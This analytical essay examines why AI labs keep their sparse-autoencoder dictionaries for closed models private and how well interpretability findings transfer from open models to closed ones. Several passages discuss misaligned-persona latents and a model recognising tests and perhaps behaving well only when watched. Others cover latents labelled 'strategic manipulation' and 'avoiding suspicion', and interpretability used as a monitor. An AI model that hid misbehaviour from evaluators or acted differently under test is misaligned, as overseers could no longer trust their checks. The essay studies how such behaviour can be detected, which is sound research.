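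Anthropic had a working dictionary for its flagship in April 2026, so the cost of training one cannot explain why outsiders don't have it. Anthropic evidently found the dictionary useful enough to help monitor an expensive training run. Its contribution is harder to judge, because Anthropic also used other methods and outsiders can't rerun the analysis without the dictionary.

These uses make a dictionary commercially valuable because a developer that finds a problem early can avoid an embarrassing release or a long investigation. But Anthropic would keep that benefit even if it published the dictionary. Competition is a reason for secrecy only if publication would help a rival or harm Anthropic.

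### What a rival could do with one

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company would try to use interpretability commercially to create a "unique advantage", especially in industries that highly value the ability to explain decisions. One of his examples is mortgage assessment, where the law can require lenders to explain their decisions and so prevent them from using models that nobody can see inside.

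A month or so earlier, Amodei had made the prospect sound more distant. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, he said that interpretability had no commercial value for about the first four years Anthropic worked on it, and that some was only starting to appear. He also said that Anthropic had published all its interpretability work so that others could benefit. That is hard to reconcile with Olah's account of case-by-case reviews, and it isn't true of the dictionaries, unless "work" means only methods and findings.

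Suppose a bank wanted to know why Claude recommended rejecting a mortgage application. Anthropic could run the application through Claude, see which latents were active, and test whether changing them altered the recommendation. A rival that had the dictionary but not Claude's internals couldn't do this. It would also need a separate dictionary for its own model to sell explanations of that model's decisions.

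A rival could train its own dictionary using methods that Anthropic and OpenAI have already published. A project in the Anthropic Fellows Program, which pairs researchers with mentors at the company, shows how well these methods transfer. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* describes how, in May 2025, the researchers trained dictionaries for Llama and Qwen models and looked for latents that became more active in emergently misaligned versions. They stopped when they learned that OpenAI had done similar work on GPT-4o. They had found some of the same kinds of latents without OpenAI's dictionary. They then released their own dictionaries for both models.

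Amodei's essay also fits poorly with the idea that Anthropic's advantage depends on secrecy. He urged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to put more resources into interpretability, and told competitors who didn't want Anthropic to gain an advantage to invest more themselves. He presumably expected Anthropic to stay ahead through its researchers' experience and its willingness to fund the work, neither of which rivals could get by downloading a dictionary.

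Keeping a dictionary secret has a few smaller advantages. Rivals could learn from its weights how well the lab trains dictionaries, for instance how many latents never become useful. The weights would also reveal the model's width, and the labels could suggest which concepts are worth looking for. These hints might save a competent rival some time, but they are worth much less than the ability to interpret Claude.

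The more plausible commercial reason is that Anthropic may want to sell access to its dictionary later. If it gave customers Claude's activations but kept the dictionary private, it could charge for interpreting them. If the dictionary were already public, customers or a start-up could do the interpretation themselves. No lab has given this as a reason, and Goodfire published the SAEs behind its paid service, which suggests that a company can release its dictionaries and still charge for a service that uses them. But a company that is unsure how it will make money from a tool may prefer to keep it private for now, particularly if it expects little in return for releasing it.

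### Stricter rules about what leaves the lab

Google DeepMind's publication rules show how commercial caution could affect whether it releases a dictionary for Gemini. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company had started holding back some research. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), Investing.com's summary of the report, describes a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals. According to the summary, former scientists told the newspaper that the company was reluctant to release studies that could help competitors or make Gemini look weak.

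Márquez writes in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* that the embargo applies to generative AI research the company considers strategic. He quotes a current researcher who could not imagine Google DeepMind releasing the transformer paper today. Google researchers published that design in 2017, and OpenAI later built its GPT models on it. The example helps explain the caution, but a rival could not use a Gemini dictionary to build its own model the way OpenAI used the transformer design.

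Google DeepMind replied that it remained committed to advancing AI research while balancing its strategic and competitive interests. According to ITdaily, the company also said that it still shares a lot of research, but acknowledged that its policy had changed. One critic, Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that the decision marked the end of an era of openness in AI research.

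Eight months later, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, so the new rules evidently allowed a very large interpretability release, at least for an open model. The Financial Times's sources said the company was holding back sensitive information about Gemini, among other things, and a Gemini dictionary would probably count as sensitive. The rules therefore fit the pattern of releases well, though none of these reports mentions dictionaries.

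In October 2026, RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль вместо безопасности* ("Control instead of safety"), relaying Reuters, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted some control over outside evaluators' reports because they feared exposing trade secrets. Anthropic said it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators, who choose their own methods and reach their own conclusions. OpenAI said it does not require full editing but usually removes confidential information. If the companies are this careful about a written report, they would probably be at least as careful about a dictionary, which contains billions of numbers derived from a model.

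### Evidence that dictionaries are worth less than researchers hoped

Some dictionaries may go unreleased because they aren't useful enough for either the labs or outsiders to care much about publishing them. The best evidence for this comes from the lab that has released the most dictionaries.

In an earlier progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic research on them. By 2025, Smith and colleagues wanted to know whether this work was proving worthwhile. They reasoned that if SAEs were going to be as useful as people hoped, they should already help with some practical task and at least perform nearly as well as simpler methods.

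The task was to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A harmful request still counted when a jailbreak disguised it or the model agreed to help. The team also made harmless prompts that looked dangerous, such as questions about how many words a harmful request contained. They used 4,046 examples for training and another 1,014 of the same kind for validation. A further 3,850 came from different datasets and used jailbreaks and disguises absent from the training data. This last set mattered most because a detector that had only learned the quirks of its training data would do badly on it.

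Smith and colleagues expected SAEs to have an advantage there over linear probes, a simpler method. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation vector, so it can easily pick up accidental patterns. A detector that uses only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to do so.

They found the opposite. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and at least 0.999 on the new one. The score is the chance that a detector rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Detectors that used a single latent did much worse and could not even fit the training data, although the best one from a retrained dictionary came close to the linear probe in some cases on the new set. Detectors that used about 20 latents could fit the training data and did well on similar examples, but were clearly worse on the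 new datasets and jailbreaks. Retraining the dictionaries on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team also trained linear probes on the dictionary's reconstructions of the activations. If the reconstructions kept everything relevant to harmful intent, these probes should have done as well as probes trained on the activations themselves.

| Score lost by using the reconstruction | Training | Similar examples | New datasets and jailbreaks |
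|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope dictionary | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Dictionary retrained on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

A loss of 0.048 means the probe misranks about one pair of prompts in twenty, compared with at most one in a thousand for the ordinary probe. The dictionaries discarded information that mattered little on familiar examples but helped with unfamiliar ones.

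It isn't clear how much of this is due to a problem with SAEs in general. Harmful intent may be too vague a concept to express with a few latents, or these dictionaries may have learned the relevant concepts badly. Smith and colleagues think a mixture of reasons is likely. They say this result alone would not have changed their priorities, but other studies had found similar problems when using SAEs to probe models, steer them and remove knowledge from them.

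In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could match the apparent benefits of SAEs on several tasks. Smith and colleagues describe this as external work, but two of the paper's five authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on the Google DeepMind study, so the two papers are not entirely independent. Anthropic researchers working on detecting biological misuse found a slight advantage for SAEs, but Smith and colleagues suspect a better conventional probe could match it.

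SAEs did help in one respect, by exposing a flaw in the data. While preparing the data, the team noticed that a latent for question marks separated harmless prompts from harmful ones surprisingly well, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. A detector could have scored well just by looking for questions, so the team removed this and other accidental patterns. This also made the linear probe's task fairer and probably improved its results on new data. Kantamneni and colleagues showed that simpler methods can find such patterns too, but Smith and colleagues were not sure they would have noticed this one without the latents.

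These results are compatible with how OpenAI and Anthropic use dictionaries. If a company knows what it wants to detect and has labelled examples, a linear probe takes less compute and probably works better. A dictionary is more useful when researchers don't know what to look for, as when OpenAI searched for what had changed in GPT-4o after training on bad advice. Smith and colleagues moved their own basic research to other topics and speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs, but they expected SAEs to remain useful for this sort of exploration.

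### Why Google DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2

*Announcing Gemma Scope 2* acknowledges the team's change in priorities and says the team still hopes others will find the dictionaries useful. The release was substantial, though some of the work may have begun before the priorities changed.

Gemma Scope 2 also applied several lessons from the disappointing experiments. Smith and colleagues had recommended training a dictionary on ordinary text and then on some chat data, and the release includes chat versions trained this way. They had also found that some latents were active on more than a tenth of tokens, often with no clear meaning, and that an extra training penalty could remove most of them. Gemma Scope 2 uses a similar penalty, as well as the Matryoshka method they had praised.

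Google DeepMind had even more reason to help others do basic research on SAEs after deciding to do less of it itself. The company could return to the subject if outsiders fixed the remaining flaws, as Smith and colleagues said they might, and it would have saved its own researchers' time if the flaws turned out to be fundamental. Releasing the dictionaries also gave up very little, since Gemma's weights were already public.

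Disappointing results give labs less incentive to release a dictionary for a closed model than for an open one. They weaken the competitive reason for secrecy, because a rival is less likely to gain anything from the files, but they also reduce the already small benefit to outsiders.

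## What results on open models show about closed ones

Researchers who can't look inside Claude or Gemini often use open models like Gemma, Llama or Qwen as proxy models, hoping their findings will also hold for the closed ones.

Suppose researchers find a latent for flattery in Gemma 3 27B, and raising it makes Gemma agree with users' mistakes. They could draw four conclusions about Gemini, listed here from the safest to the riskiest:

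- **The method carries over.** A dictionary trained on Gemini would also give latents that people can label and use for steering.
- **Similar latents exist.** Gemini's dictionary would also contain a latent for flattery.
- **The latents play the same part in behaviour.** Raising Gemini's flattery latent would also make it agree with mistakes.
- **Absence carries over.** If Gemma has no latent for, say, hiding an error from the user, Gemini has none either.

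### Whether the methods carry over

The evidence that results on open models carry over to closed ones is strongest for methods, because labs have tried them on their closed models. SAEs produced interpretable latents in GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, as well as in GPT-2 small, Gemma and Llama.

Circuit tracing spread from Claude 3.5 Haiku to open models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, report that several versions of the method, built by different teams, reproduced many of the original findings. The graphs generally made sense, although some parts were uninterpretable and others were missing. McDougall and colleagues found, as Anthropic had, that cross-layer transcoders produce simpler graphs than single-layer ones.

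A method can also produce the same error in both open and closed models. There is evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry. Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs don't capture this structure and instead show what looks like a lookup table, with separate latents for particular combinations of numbers. If circuit tracing found the same lookup table in Claude and Gemma, the match might come partly from the transcoders. McDougall and colleagues list as an open question whether Gemma 3 4B adds the way Anthropic found in Claude.

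Different methods can also give different accounts of a single model. Goodfire used transcoders to study how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where a sensible answer has to be above 11. An earlier study had explained this ability without transcoders. Goodfire found some useful latents, but many were active only for a narrow range of starting years, and one favoured even answers after odd years, which doesn't help with the task. Goodfire thinks the results hint at differences in how such tools break down a computation. So a difference between results on Gemma and Claude may come from the tools used.

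### Whether similar latents exist

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared how latents are arranged in two models. Comparing the latents' directions entry by entry would be meaningless because the models have different axes. The team ran the same text through both models and paired each latent in one with the latent in the other whose activity matched it most closely. If the arrangements are similar and the latents for "king" and "queen" lie close together in one model, their partners should lie close together in the other. The team then checked whether the real pairs gave more similar arrangements than random pairs.

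Lan and colleagues found that latents shared between models were arranged similarly, at least in the middle layers. The models ranged from Pythia 70M, a tiny research model, to Gemma 2 9B. But the result applies only to filtered pairs of latents. They removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces and the like, and kept only pairs that shared a keyword among their five strongest tokens. This would mostly exclude latents with no real counterpart, so the study is better evidence of how shared latents are arranged than of how many latents are shared.

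Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, converted the residual stream of one model directly into that of another:

$$x_B \approx A\,x_A + c$$

Here $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the two models' activations on the same text, and $A$ and $c$ are a matrix and an offset that the researchers fit. Multiplying a latent's direction in the first model by $A$ gives an estimate of its direction in the second. Chen and colleagues used this method to transfer whole dictionaries between models of different sizes, and concluded that small and large models represent things in very similar ways. Starting from a transferred dictionary could halve the compute needed to train one for a larger model.

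Fitting the map's parameters, $A$ and $c$, requires activations from both models. Anthropic could fit a map from Gemma to Claude to learn how good a proxy Gemma is for Claude, but nobody outside the company could.

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary for four open models, each with about a billion parameters and from a different developer. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share the same list of latents. In half of the training steps, the researchers selected the active latents by scaling each model's scores so that no model could dominate, adding them up, and keeping the 128 highest. In the other half, they used only one model's scores, so that the dictionary would also work when only one model was available.

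The shared dictionary was almost as accurate as four separate ones:

| Model | Variance explained by its own dictionary | Variance explained by the shared dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 83.8% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3.2 | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 | 81.2% | 79.5% |
| Gemma 3 | 86.8% | 82.1% |

When each model selected its 128 latents separately, an average of 59 per token were common to all four. Training had encouraged this overlap, so it doesn't show that the models would have arrived at the same latents independently. Adding new models to the finished dictionary is a somewhat fairer test. Ognev and colleagues froze the shared latents and trained only an encoder and a decoder for Hunyuan-1.8B, a Tencent model that came out after the dictionary. The result was as accurate as a dictionary trained for Hunyuan alone.

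Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the latents mean the same thing in each model. The team therefore looked for latents matching 13 families of concepts from earlier interpretability research, including Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet. A latent had to respond to the concept in all four models, and its strongest activations on new text had to confirm this. Six latents passed. Most candidates failed, often because they tracked a related topic instead of the concept. This suggests that a latent reported in Claude may not have a close counterpart in other models. However, the test was strict and the models were very small, so the result doesn't show that the other concepts are missing from them.

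A missing counterpart is also weak evidence that two models differ, because even two dictionaries for the same model often contain different latents. In the comparison of dictionaries that differed only in their random starting weights, about 30% of the latents for Llama 3 8B had a close match.

Lan et al. and Ognev et al. compared only open models, with at most 9 billion parameters in their main experiments. Ognev et al. acknowledge that they haven't tested larger ones. Gemma and Llama are similar, and Claude is also a transformer trained on large amounts of human text, so it probably shares many latents with both, but no outsider has measured how many.

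### From base models to chat models

A closed flagship is normally a chat model, so it matters whether chat training changes a base model's latents. The Gemma 2 9B result described earlier suggests that most latents survive, and McDougall and colleagues relied on this when they built their chat dictionaries from the base ones. Ognev and colleagues added the chat version of Llama 3.2 1B to their shared dictionary, which did as well on that model as a dictionary trained specially for it.

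A dictionary trained on a base model usually fits the chat version imperfectly. On Mistral 7B, the base model's dictionary explained 60.9% of the variance in the chat model's activations, compared with 69.2% for a dictionary trained on the chat model itself. These figures exclude the fewer than 1% of tokens with abnormally large activations, on which the base model's dictionary failed. On the first generation of Gemma 2B, the transfer failed altogether, apparently because chat training had changed the weights by an unusually large amount.

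A dictionary trained on the base model can also explain most of a chat model's activity and still miss the parts that matter for safety. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) points out that many of the behaviours researchers care about first appear during chat-tuning. A new habit of flattering users might involve only a few latents and barely affect the average reconstruction error.

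### Whether latents play the same part

The shared dictionary also lets researchers directly compare what latents mean with what they do. Ognev and colleagues scored how well each latent's label described the text that activated it, and these scores correlated at about 0.9 between models (1 would be perfect agreement). They also scored whether changing the latent produced the labelled concept in the output, and those scores correlated at only 0.37 to 0.46. The team calls this partial alignment, and notes that two models may recognise the same thing but use the information differently.

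Some results from closed models have held up well on open ones. One is OpenAI's discovery of latents for misaligned personas in GPT-4o. An Anthropic Fellows project trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on bad medical advice and looked for similar latents. Switching off ten relevant latents in one layer of each model greatly reduced the share of misaligned answers, though some remained. The same latents had also become more active, though less so, in models trained on good medical advice, which surprised the researchers. The latents seem to play a similar part in all three models, but the open-model results don't fully explain what makes them more active.

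Circuit-tracing results on multi-step reasoning have also carried over to open models. When Lindsey and colleagues prompted Gemma 2 2B with "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", latents for Texas became active first, followed by latents for saying "Austin". The model also had a direct path from Dallas to Austin. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports similar results from Llama 3.1 8B when one of Anthropic's case studies was repeated with ordinary neurons instead of transcoder latents. This makes it less likely that the transcoders created the original finding.

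Lindsey and colleagues admit that the behaviour they can study in small models is often less "exciting" than what Anthropic found in Haiku. One would also most expect models to work alike on simple facts and short chains of reasoning. Planning ahead is a harder test of whether they do, and the open models have behaved differently from Haiku on it.

### Rhyme planning in Claude and in open models

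Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the opening line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before Haiku began the next line. When the researchers suppressed these latents and raised one for "green", the final word changed, but only if they intervened at the line break. In a separate test on 25 poems, raising the latent for a new word made Haiku end the line with that word 70% of the time. Haiku seemed to pick a rhyme first, then write a line leading up to it. According to *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), nobody outside Anthropic has checked the experiment from start to finish, because the model and its transcoder are both private.

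*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that the chat version of Gemma 2 2B continued the same opening line with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." This rhymes, but the researchers found no evidence that Gemma had planned it. Suppressing the "habit" latents had also changed the words leading up to the rhyme in Claude, but it did not change them in Gemma.

Jacopin repeated Anthropic's intervention on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, in seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. As in Claude, the intervention worked at only one position in each combination. In Claude that position was the line break, but in the open models it was the last token before the rhyming word or, in one case, the token before that. The new word became likely enough to affect the text in only two combinations, where its probability rose to 0.48 and 0.85.

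The open models may have planned a rhyme but had no chance to use it, because Jacopin's prompts didn't leave them a line to write. So Jacopin also steered at the line break and let the models write the whole next line. In 703 of 720 lines, the new word became the first word of the line and the rhyme stayed the same. The models used the altered activations to choose the next word, not one several words later.

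Jacopin had no attribution graphs for these transcoders, so he couldn't find latents the way Anthropic did, and the transcoders had far fewer latents than Anthropic's. Either difference could have made him miss a plan. In a last experiment, Jacopin avoided both problems by replacing the model's entire residual stream at the line break, in every layer, with the one from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he left the activations alone. This is fairly good evidence that these small models don't hold a rhyme plan at the line break. Jacopin takes the result as a limit on how far Anthropic's finding extends, not as a refutation.

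Size probably explains part of the difference. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Ameisen works at Anthropic and helped develop circuit tracing. They count a model as planning only if its representation of a future word both causes it to produce that word and influences the words before it. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to anticipate "accountant" to write "an" instead of "a".

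Where "an" was correct, the 14-billion-parameter model usually wrote it, while the two smallest models always wrote "a". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models often failed, but multiplying the activity of their "accountant" latents by five made them much more likely to write "an". These latents already pushed the models toward "an", but often too weakly to change the answer. Someone who compared only the lists of latents would have missed this difference between the medium-sized and larger models.

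Rhyming needs more foresight. The larger Qwen3 models correctly rhymed more than half of their couplets and often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but unlike Claude Haiku, even they seldom planned far ahead.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) extends the comparison to larger models by training probes to read the coming rhyme from activations, some at the line break and others at later positions. If a model settles on a rhyme before starting the line, the line-break probe should have an advantage. In Gemma 3, this advantage grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. In the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, it was clear only in the largest model tested.

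A probe can find information that a model never uses, so the probe result doesn't by itself meet Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning. It does suggest that the contrast between Claude and the smallest open models comes more from size than from something peculiar to Claude. But Anthropic has not disclosed Haiku's size, and Haiku's training also differs from that of Gemma and Qwen. Outsiders can compare open models of different sizes to see when planning appears, but they can't run the same experiment on Claude.

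### What an open model's lack of a behaviour shows

If Anthropic's result is right, Claude 3.5 Haiku selects its rhymes in advance. Someone who had studied only Gemma 2 2B might have concluded that language models select rhymes at the last moment.

Finding a behaviour in an open model is usually more informative than failing to find it. Suppose researchers think there is a 50% chance that a closed model has some worrying behaviour. They also think that an open proxy would share the behaviour 30% of the time if the closed model has it, and would show it only 5% of the time if the closed model doesn't. (These numbers are hypothetical.) If they find it in the proxy, the probability for the closed model rises to

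$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.30}{0.5 \times 0.30 + 0.5 \times 0.05} \approx 86\%.$$

If they don't find it, the probability falls only to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.70}{0.5 \times 0.70 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 42\%.$$

The second result would be much stronger evidence about the closed model if the open proxy were as large and trained similarly, because the proxy would then be more likely to share the behaviour.

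Researchers also have to be sure that the open model lacks the behaviour, and failing to find a latent for it in a dictionary is poor evidence of that. The dictionary leaves out part of the model's activity, and another dictionary for the same model might have contained the latent. Jacopin makes a similar point about steering, which can reveal a plan only if the chosen latents are involved in it.

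Google DeepMind says that covering every size of Gemma 3 in Gemma Scope 2 is "essential for studying emergent behaviors that only appear at scale". Its example is C2S Scale, a 27-billion-parameter model that helped identify a possible new route to treating cancer. Gemma Scope 2 has no dictionary for C2S Scale, so the example only illustrates the kind of behaviour the company hopes the tools will explain. If some behaviours first appear at 27 billion parameters, others may first appear well above that, and Gemma 3 could not be used to study them.

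Whether results on open models apply to closed ones depends on training as well as size. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* that the mechanisms they followed stayed consistent across model sizes and during training. This supports using small models to study mechanisms that develop early in training. But they also note that most research on models' internal mechanisms looks only at the end of pretraining, while most deployed models are trained further.

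Recognising a test is one behaviour that may depend on this later training. Anthropic found signs that Claude sometimes recognises that it is being tested, and a lab might worry that a model behaves well only when it does so. If Gemma showed no sign of telling tests from real use, that would be weak evidence about Claude, which has had different training and is probably much better at detecting the artificial details in a test. Even if Gemma did recognise tests, it might rely on different clues and respond to them differently.

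### Stronger open models

One reply is that these problems should shrink as open models improve. By 2026, Neuronpedia listed dictionaries for newer open models, including Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3 32B.

Rhyme planning gives a rough idea of how far open models lag behind closed ones on a single ability. Google released Gemma 3 27B in March 2025, about four months after Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku. If the line-break probe's advantage is a sign of planning, open models were at most about four months behind. Research on open models took longer to catch up. *Where's the Plan?* appeared about fourteen months after Anthropic published its rhyme result in March 2025.

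This is only one ability, and Haiku was not Anthropic's strongest model, so the lag behind a flagship could be much longer. An overall measure of the gap, such as the difference in benchmark scores, would not settle the matter either. Two models can get the same score in different ways, and a benchmark of mathematics or programming doesn't measure whether a model plans, flatters users or recognises tests.

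More capable open models let researchers study behaviour that small models lack and check whether a mechanism changes as models grow, as Hanna and Ameisen did with Qwen3. A trend across several sizes is better evidence about a larger model than a result at one size. But the largest open models often have no public dictionary, partly because larger models need larger dictionaries, so researchers may end up studying a smaller model that is a weaker proxy for closed ones.

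Even a large open model that matched Claude on every benchmark could have learned different habits, because it was trained on different conversations and rewards. An open model might be a closer proxy for a closed model from the same developer, if the developer reuses its data and methods. Gemma may therefore be more informative about Gemini than about Claude, and gpt-oss may be more informative about OpenAI's closed models than about other developers' models. Anthropic does not appear to have released an open language model, so researchers interested in Claude have to rely on other companies' models.

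## How outsiders can check claims about closed models

Outsiders can learn a good deal about language models in general by studying Gemma and Qwen, but they can't determine from these models whether a developer is right about its own closed model. For example, Anthropic estimated that Claude was aware of being tested on 26% of the SWE-bench Verified problems. If outside researchers measured 2% or 60% in Gemma, Anthropic's figure could still be right, and they would have to measure Claude to show that it was wrong.

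Outside checks matter more because interpretability results aren't usually reliable. Two studies from 2026 used tests on open models to show how easily a dictionary, or the label on a latent, can look better than it is. Outsiders can't run the same tests on the dictionaries for GPT-4 and Claude.

### Comparing dictionaries with handicapped versions

A dictionary with tens of thousands of latents will contain some that respond mostly to sport or to French by chance. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* examines how much of a dictionary's apparent quality remains when researchers prevent part of it from learning.

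The researchers began with artificial activations, each a sum of about 20 directions from a known list of 3,200 in a 100-dimensional space. They trained four kinds of dictionary, each with 3,200 latents, to recover the list. In the more realistic version of the test, some directions occurred far more often than others. All four dictionaries explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, which keeps the k largest values as OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 does, recovered 43%.

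For the test on real activations, the researchers trained their own dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. They couldn't simply download Gemma Scope, because they wanted to compare normal dictionaries with handicapped ones trained on the same data from the same starting point. They handicapped them in three ways:

- With a frozen decoder, every latent keeps a random direction, and only the encoder learns.
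- With a frozen encoder, random numbers determine which texts activate each latent most, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The table gives results for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. The probing score measures how accurately a single latent can identify a concept, such as a language or a news topic, where guessing would give 0.5. The editing score is high if changing latents alters one fact (the country Paris is in) but leaves others alone (the language Parisians speak).

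| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The researchers also had a language model describe 200 latents from each dictionary and use the descriptions to predict which passages would activate each latent. Its predictions were correct 90% of the time for the normal dictionary and 88% for the soft-frozen one.

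The paper's abstract says that the handicapped dictionaries "match" normal ones, which is too strong. According to its appendix, normal dictionaries did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The soft-frozen decoder also has more freedom than its name suggests. A latent that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach 0.6 with a meaningful direction at right angles to that starting direction. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so a latent that reaches 0.6 can learn quite a lot.

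When the researchers raised the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, a latent could reach only about 0.31 with such a direction. Probing scores fell slightly, to 0.637, and editing scores to 0.681. So a dictionary can score fairly well with very little freedom to choose its directions. The paper presents this as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict against SAEs, which seems right. Good scores are weak evidence that individual latents match anything the model represents.

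Each of these dictionaries needed activations from 500 million tokens and took about 12 hours to train on one Nvidia A100 chip. Anthropic and OpenAI could run the comparison on their own models, but outsiders would need a large supply of activations from Claude or GPT-4, which published dictionaries would not provide. The result bears on Anthropic's evidence that its latents are easier to interpret than neurons, since the latents of a handicapped dictionary might also have been easier to interpret.

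### Testing "reasoning" latents

Researchers often look for latents involved in reasoning by comparing a model's activity on worked solutions with its activity on ordinary text. A latent that responds only to the word "wait" would pass this test, because worked solutions are full of words like "wait" and "let". Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* that sparse dictionaries are especially likely to pick up such words.

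Suppose the word "wait" adds 1.0 to an activation along one direction, while the reasoning itself adds 0.1 along each of a hundred others. The two contributions have the same total length. If the dictionary sets every value below 0.2 to zero, it keeps the contribution from "wait" and removes all of the contribution from the reasoning.

Ma and colleagues mainly studied the chat versions of Gemma 3 4B and 12B, using dictionaries from Gemma Scope 2. They also used Galichin and colleagues' dictionary for an open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. For each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset, they picked the 100 latents whose activity best separated reasoning from ordinary text. They then inserted into ordinary text a few of the words or short phrases that most strongly activated each latent, and checked whether the latent became more active.

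In the main experiments, between 45% and 90% of the latents showed an effect. That range includes small effects, and the researchers counted the strongest result from several ways of inserting the words, which makes an effect easier to find. Counting only large effects, the range was 23% to 66%.

Ma and colleagues examined 248 of the latents that had passed. They used Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, to propose what each one responded to and then look for evidence that it did not track reasoning. Over up to ten rounds, Gemini wrote passages without reasoning that were meant to activate the latent, and reworded the reasoning passages that had activated it most. A passage without reasoning counted against the latent if it produced at least half the latent's highest activity on reasoning text. A reworded passage counted against it if activity fell below a twentieth of that maximum. Ma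 and colleagues classified none of the 248 as genuine reasoning latents.

This standard is demanding, and perhaps few latents for any abstract concept would survive ten rounds of attack by a strong language model. Ma and colleagues also note that a model could spread its reasoning over many latents, which a search for single latents would miss. Their steering test adds little because the intervention may simply have disrupted the model. Raising one latent cut Gemma's score on a set of hard science questions from 37.9% to 13.6%, below the 25% that guessing would give on questions with four options.

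Every step required running new text through the model, so neither a feature browser nor a dictionary's weights alone would have been enough. Anthropic uses equally ambitious labels for its private latents, such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion" in Claude Mythos Preview. The results on Gemma suggest that these latents might respond to words that often appear in stories about manipulation rather than to manipulation itself, though they don't show that the labels are wrong. Anthropic ran a test of this kind on its code-error latent in 2024. On the open models, the whole procedure took about three hours per configuration on a single chip, so the compute required would hardly prevent Anthropic from repeating it for a few important latents.

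### What critics could do from published material

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, written soon after the study of Claude 3 Sonnet appeared, shows that a careful reader can check some claims about a closed model without access to it. Its main objection is that naming latents after the examples that activate them most strongly gives a false sense of security. The critic estimates from Anthropic's graph that the Golden Gate latent is clearly about the bridge in less than 10% of the cases where it is active, and compares the label to calling water "the drowning liquid".

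The objection matters in practice because a developer who shut down an AI system whenever its code-error latent became active would get many false alarms. Raising the threshold would reduce them but let some real errors through. In the discussion below the critique, one of the critic's co-authors replied that strong activations matter more, a point similar to one in Anthropic's paper. The critic then suggested ignoring activity below about half of a latent's maximum, but did not know how often any latent in Claude exceeds that level, which Anthropic could easily have counted.

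The critic also tried to check whether larger dictionaries keep the latents found in smaller ones. Anthropic had listed 22 additional safety-related latents from its smallest dictionary. By comparing labels, the critic matched seven of them to latents listed for the largest dictionary, and concluded that the method does not find a consistent set. A commenter objected that Anthropic's list was probably not exhaustive, and was 80% confident that the largest dictionary contained counterparts for at least some of the others, but said nobody could check this without Anthropic's help.

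The dictionaries' weights alone would do much to settle this dispute. Anyone who had them could compare each of the 22 directions with all 34 million in the largest dictionary, even if Anthropic had rotated both dictionaries in the same way.

Anthropic found that correlations above 0.3 between latents and earlier neurons were rare, and took this to mean that the latents did not simply duplicate individual neurons. The critic simulated random data and got correlations below 0.02, so 0.3 looked very high. Both observations can be true. A neuron and a latent that both respond to computer code will be far more correlated than random data, but a correlation of 0.3 still means that the neuron accounts for only 9% of the latent's variance.

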